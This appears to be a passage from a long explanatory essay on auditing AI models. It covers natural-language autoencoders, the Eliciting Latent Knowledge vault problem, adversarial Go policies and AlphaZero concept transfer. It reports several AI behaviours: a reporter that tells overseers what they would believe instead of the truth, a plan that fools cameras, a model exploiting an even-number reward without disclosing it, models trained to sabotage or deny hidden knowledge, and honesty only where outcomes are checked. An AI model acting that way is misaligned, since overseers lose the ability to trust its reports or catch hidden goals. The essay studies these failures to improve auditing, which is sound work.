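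So an automated audit can find a cue no one suspected, as clustering did with the padding around the aeroplanes, but the agent still has to think of the right edit. It was able to rename the parameters because a name is a separate piece of text that is easy to change, and because anyone who reads code knows names can mislead.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether white-box tools help predict the results of such edits. A language model read a conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change the answer, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate from 87% to 3%, so that claim was true.

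The predictor could use one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. All three had helped in auditing games, but here none improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, and an automated overnight search for better instructions and settings didn't change it. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

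The test gives the predictor a written suspected cause at the start, so a tool would get no credit for suggesting causes nobody had thought of. Still, the same kinds of tools had looked useful on planted behaviours, and the result is a good reason to doubt that those gains carry over.

How Karvonen and colleagues chose their test cases matters more for unnameable cues. They wanted behaviours with a coherent cause, so they used language models as judges to remove cases that lacked one, cases in which an edit changed several things at once, and cases that didn't reproduce reliably. For example, they wanted to exclude a story whose protagonist changed from Sarah to Anna after slight changes in wording. They accept that such effects may have explanations, but don't expect anyone to predict them from anything people can currently put into words.

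That is close to a definition of an unnameable cue. A model that relied on one would change its answer after some edits and not others, with no pattern that a judge could describe, and the filter would probably remove it. The filter would remove a great deal of meaningless instability too, and there is no obvious way to tell the two apart. (The tools did no better without the filters, so the filters don't explain their failure.)

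### Turning activations into sentences

Natural-language autoencoders might seem well suited to unsuspected cues, because the auditor doesn't have to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

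1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always answering with the average. Training the two copies together brought the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, generated by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might attend to after reading a passage. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style.

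The method has helped to explain at least one behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by searching the training data, where they found such examples.

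In the game with the planted liking for reward models, agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the hidden goal without access to the training data. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the autoencoder's descriptions linked this to known biases of reward models. But the model had learned about those biases from documents that named them, so its training had supplied words for its behaviour. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

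### Does a good reconstruction explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first says that the activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the wording led the reconstructor to a different activation. Šekrst and Geld compare a good reconstruction to one of Hans's correct answers.

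*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment published on the Alignment Forum, supports them. It trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The two scored almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder started on only the part of each summary about the last word still scored 0.67. The experiment used one small model, and only 7.6% of even the ordinary autoencoder's claims were plausible. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, but far fewer claims about details were.

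The developers can reply that they didn't rely on the score alone. They edited descriptions and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. If Δ is the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and the original text, they replaced the activation h with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet and had apparently planned to end it with "rabbit". After the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, the model ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. In another, the user asked for an odd number but the instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after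 a random push of the same kind. The second experiment is better evidence, because the edit did more than add the desired answer to the text. But it was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it didn't seem to replicate on the publicly available version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but say that the intervention, rather than the reconstruction, provided the verification. They add that the edited activation might represent a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way. They also object that nobody knows the truth about a real model's hidden goals, so the check is unavailable in the cases where an auditor needs it.

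Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but their last objection goes too far. Nobody had planted the language switching, and the researchers could still test their explanation. An auditor can change an activation in any model and observe the effect, whether or not anyone knows the model's true goal. It also matters less to an auditor whether a state counts as a belief than whether the model's answers depend on it. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend this kind of test for claims about what an activation does, so the two sides agree on the procedure more than the critique's title suggests.

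### When the cue has no name

Editing a description can only change information that the description contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold information that it cannot put into words, such as a planted secret trigger, even when other methods can detect it. The reconstruction score gives a rough upper limit on how much could be missing in this way, since a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Most of that variation may come from harmless detail or imperfect training. One could replace an activation with its reconstruction and see whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. If it did, the behaviour might depend on something the text left out, although the replacement could also have damaged the model in other ways.

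The successes with Gemma's code and with Russian answers are good evidence that audits can now find cues nobody suspected beforehand. But in each case the investigators described the cue in a sentence and then tested it, so these successes are not evidence about cues that have no name. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit of one model finds nothing. If the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, as the best tool in the benchmark did, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that this model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At 22%, the average for the hardest models, it falls to about 8%. If the behaviour has no name and the audit would find it only 2% of the time, which is an invented but plausible figure, the chance falls only to 9.8%.

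An auditor might notice that something is wrong with a model without being able to describe it, as Pfungst did before he had seen the head jerk. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test that comes closer to this. A person working with an auditing agent had to pick out the models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and sabotage is easy to name once seen. But a game for unnameable cues would need the same kind of scoring, since auditors could succeed by picking out the altered model even if nobody could describe what was wrong with it.

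## Auditing a model whose concepts exceed the auditor's

The people who exposed shortcuts in the earlier cases understood the task better than the system did. Pfungst knew the sum of 3 and 4, and the researchers who cut the copyright tag out of a photograph could still see the horse in it. Future models may understand some situations so much better than their auditors that the auditors cannot tell whether an answer is right. Hiding the intended signal exposed cues in speech recordings, but an auditor who doesn't know what the signal is can't use that test.

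### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge those plans only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look as good to them as one that keeps it safe.

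The predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the swap somewhere. Information that a model uses but doesn't reveal in its output is called latent knowledge, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it. The auditors are asking the model an ordinary question, whether the diamond is still there. They still have the intended concept, but they can no longer tell when it applies because they don't understand what the plan does.

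More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on the sensors, because a clever enough plan might fool every one, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People would train it on cases they can judge confidently, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

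At least two reporters would do perfectly in training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal state z into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, x:

direct translator's answer = T(z),

human simulator's answer = H(x).

The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, and differ when a plan fools people. Learning the second reporter would be concept substitution, with "a person would think the diamond is there" as the proxy for "the diamond is there".

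More human labels cannot favour the translator, because every label is itself a human judgement, H(x). The simulator matches all of them by definition. The translator gets a bad mark each time the labellers were fooled:

errors of the simulator = 0,

errors of the translator = number of examples where T(z) ≠ H(x).

Suppose people label 1,000 videos, of which 30 involve tampering, and they notice it in only 10. The simulator scores 1,000 out of 1,000. The translator scores 980, because the labels count its 20 correct warnings as mistakes. Doubling the number of similar videos would double these "mistakes". Leaving out the videos that might fool people would only produce a tie. CoinRun's designers could break a similar tie by moving the coin, but breaking this one would require cases in which the diamond is gone, the video looks fine, and the label is still correct.

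### Could better labels break the tie?

One way to get correctly labeled cases that fool human observers is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, the observers happen to check three others, and only the operator knows that the camera image is false. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer fails on this case, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, still passes. That reporter would miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

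People could try to close that gap by using AI assistants to learn more about the world. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could fall short even if the assistants are honest, because ordinary network training may acquire some knowledge with much less compute than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Assistants built with the same amount of compute would then lag behind the predictor.

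A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the picture that predicts best may not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber. Someone who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

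Better labels rule out cruder proxies, but a subtler one replaces them each time. The reporter can move from reporting what a person believes to reporting what a careful person would believe, and then what the best-informed person would believe.

### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

If more than one solution fits the labels equally well, training could favour one by penalising something other than wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and look for a counterexample to each.

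| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reading a huge predictor may take longer than imitating a person |
| Waiting for the final video | The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft | If a robber fixes the camera first, "nobody will notice" may be settled before the theft |
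| Working with many predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | The reporter can check which predictor it has and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | A more elaborate reporter can keep its answers consistent |

The first row turns the earlier argument about simplicity into a worry about size. Let c be the complexity of a model of human reasoning and t(N) the complexity of a translation for a predictor of size N. The translator is the simpler reporter only while

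t(N) < c.

Human reasoning doesn't get more complex with a bigger predictor, so c stays the same. If t(N) keeps growing, a preference for simple rules will eventually favour the simulator. Nobody knows how fast t(N) grows for real networks, or whether it stops growing at some point. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse much of what the predictor has already computed.

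The counterexamples in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" are weaker evidence than a list of five failures may suggest. The report counts a method as failed if there is one plausible case that defeats it, however unlikely. It also considers it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. It sets such a high standard because a method that works for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning.

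Another objection to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is that its imaginary predictor is too tidy. The predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and real neural networks are messier. The paper replies that a method that works on a messy network should also work on a tidy one, and that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. This seems right as a defence of the test case, but it doesn't show how often a real network would learn to simulate a human's answers instead of reporting what it knows.

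### Attempts since 2025

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters and proposes to train a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good. The model is meant to learn how answers change as oversight improves and to continue that trend in use, answering as if an ideal evaluator were checking. But the trend could naturally lead to either the truth or the opinion of a very well-informed person, and the training data may not distinguish the two.

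Other researchers have tested whether they can extract knowledge that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they could recover it both by questioning the model and by reading its activations. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The best methods for extracting the knowledge relied on prefilling, which also did well in the auditing benchmark.

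*MechELK* (2026) finds the activations that carry some knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's answer, and changes them to make the model state that knowledge. It claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

These results are useful for studying concealment, but the researchers already understood what they were looking for. They had chosen the secrets themselves, and counting a model's wrong answers requires knowing the right ones. A test of the vault problem needs questions that people get wrong and another way to find the answers. Board games provide that other way, because the rules decide who won.

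### What a superhuman Go program misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups that they completely surround. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time of the study, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that KataGo badly misjudges certain large groups whose stones form a ring. In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before its opponent captured the ring.

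The researchers found this by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour. The second program was a poor player in general and lost to human amateurs. An auditor therefore doesn't have to be better than a model to expose its mistakes, if there is a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the auditor's own judgment.

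People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. But an expert with the game records could see and describe the mistake, and people could easily explain the defence to beginners. In this one respect, amateurs had a better concept than the program. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails for large ones. If so, a program with superhuman results was using a shortcut much like those of the image classifiers.

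The flaw was harder to repair than to find. KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained a new opponent, or retrained an old one, to play against each defended program. The table shows how often those opponents won by exploiting ring-shaped groups.

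| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against opponents the program had already met. The opponent that had beaten the original KataGo won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. But the retrained opponents found new kinds of ring, which a person would handle no differently from the old ones. The December 2023 version also made an unrelated blunder, giving away two stones for no good reason.

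Tseng and colleagues built the different network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the problem. It had the same weakness, so they suspect the cause is either that these programs learn by playing against themselves or something about deep learning more generally.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts from a superhuman chess program that had learned by playing against itself. They looked for the concepts behind the program's plans without specifying them in advance.

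They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. A candidate concept is a direction v, with as few active components as possible, that satisfies

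v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The concept is then something that the chosen line has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Next they tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder by checking whether patterns from human games could reconstruct the concept as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games:

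novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A concept had to have a positive score no matter how many patterns were used. Together, the filters would leave about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, three or four each. They solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

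| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' overall score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no control group, the result is only a proof of concept, as the researchers say. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general, though players at this level do that anyway.

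One of the concepts involved quiet moves that improve a player's position and prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, then retreated the bishop. The weakness made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that their own description may not capture the concept fully. If the improvement is real, people can learn to use a concept that nobody can fully describe, so an auditor may not always need to name a concept to understand it well enough to use it.

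The filter tested whether another version of AlphaZero could learn a concept, so the 97.6% rejection rate doesn't measure how many concepts are beyond people. Many of the rejected candidates may have applied to only a single position or been no use to the student. But the filter does skew the sample, much as ease of discovery skews the record of known shortcuts. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a machine had already learned from a few examples, and they still made no progress on five of the 13.

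### Outcomes that people can check

Both game studies relied on game results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers could see that KataGo was losing without understanding rings. The chess study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and agreeing with AlphaZero more often counts as progress because its results show that it plays better than people do. In a field without such results, someone who agreed with a model more often after studying its answers might have learned something or picked up its mistakes.

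The vault's outcome can be checked too, since someone can go in and look. In the example with 1,000 videos, inspecting the diamond each time would reverse the scores, giving the translator 1,000 and the simulator 980. But the inspection comes after the plan has run, when the diamond may be gone. KataGo, by contrast, could lose thousands of games without harming anyone, and it had no way to change the score.

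Many real tasks fall between these extremes. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis that a model made from an X-ray, but only for patients who get a biopsy. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem matches what they meant to prove. For some questions, such as whether an argument is persuasive for good reasons or a long research plan is safe to carry out, human judgement may be the only check available until it is too late for another to help.

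A model trained and audited on checkable tasks may not be trustworthy on tasks that can't be checked. It could learn to report the truth where someone will measure the outcome and to say what people find convincing everywhere else, and it would still pass every test with a measured outcome. Whether models tend to learn this split rule or a general habit of honesty is an empirical question that the game studies don't address.

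### Would capable models share our concepts?

Optimists can reply that models' concepts will stay close to human ones, because human concepts are useful for understanding the world. The same chess program provides some evidence for this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. A method that looked for patterns without human labels also found several that people could interpret.

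As with race in X-rays, being able to read a concept from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The Go programs show that a superhuman system can lack a useful human concept even after training on many examples of it. Some of what Schut and colleagues found also seems to have been new to world champions. The evidence from games therefore suggests that human and machine concepts overlap heavily, but that each side has some the other lacks. A plan to deceive a camera could exploit those gaps.

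Even if a model had all our concepts, the vault problem would remain unsolved. Christiano and colleagues count a case against a method only if the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong, so their counterexamples already assume that the model has the concept of a diamond in a room. A model with all our concepts would also have the concept of what people believe, and training could still teach it to report that instead of whether the diamond is there. Shared concepts should still help by shortening the translation from the model's concepts to ours, which would make a preference for simple rules more likely to favour honesty.

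### Can models audit one another?

If people can't follow a model, another model may be able to. Auditing agents can already find some behaviours that researchers planted, and the chess study suggests that one network can learn another's unfamiliar concepts efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a concept, an early version of AlphaZero did as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training. But a second model that has learned the first one's concepts still has to report what it finds, and people would have to decide whether it was translating those concepts or simulating what a person would conclude.

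A second model is also less useful if it has the same blind spots. The chance that two auditors both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed).

If each misses 10% of problems independently, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of whatever the first misses, they miss 5%.

Different Go programs shared some blind spots. The program that Wang and colleagues had trained only against KataGo also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the program chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and human players who understood the weakness went on to beat several different Go programs. Using one of these programs to check another's judgement of a ring of stones might have produced two confident wrong answers. Language models from different companies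 may share fewer weaknesses than Go programs do, or more, since they learn from much of the same text. To measure the overlap, researchers would need problems whose answers they could establish without relying on either model.
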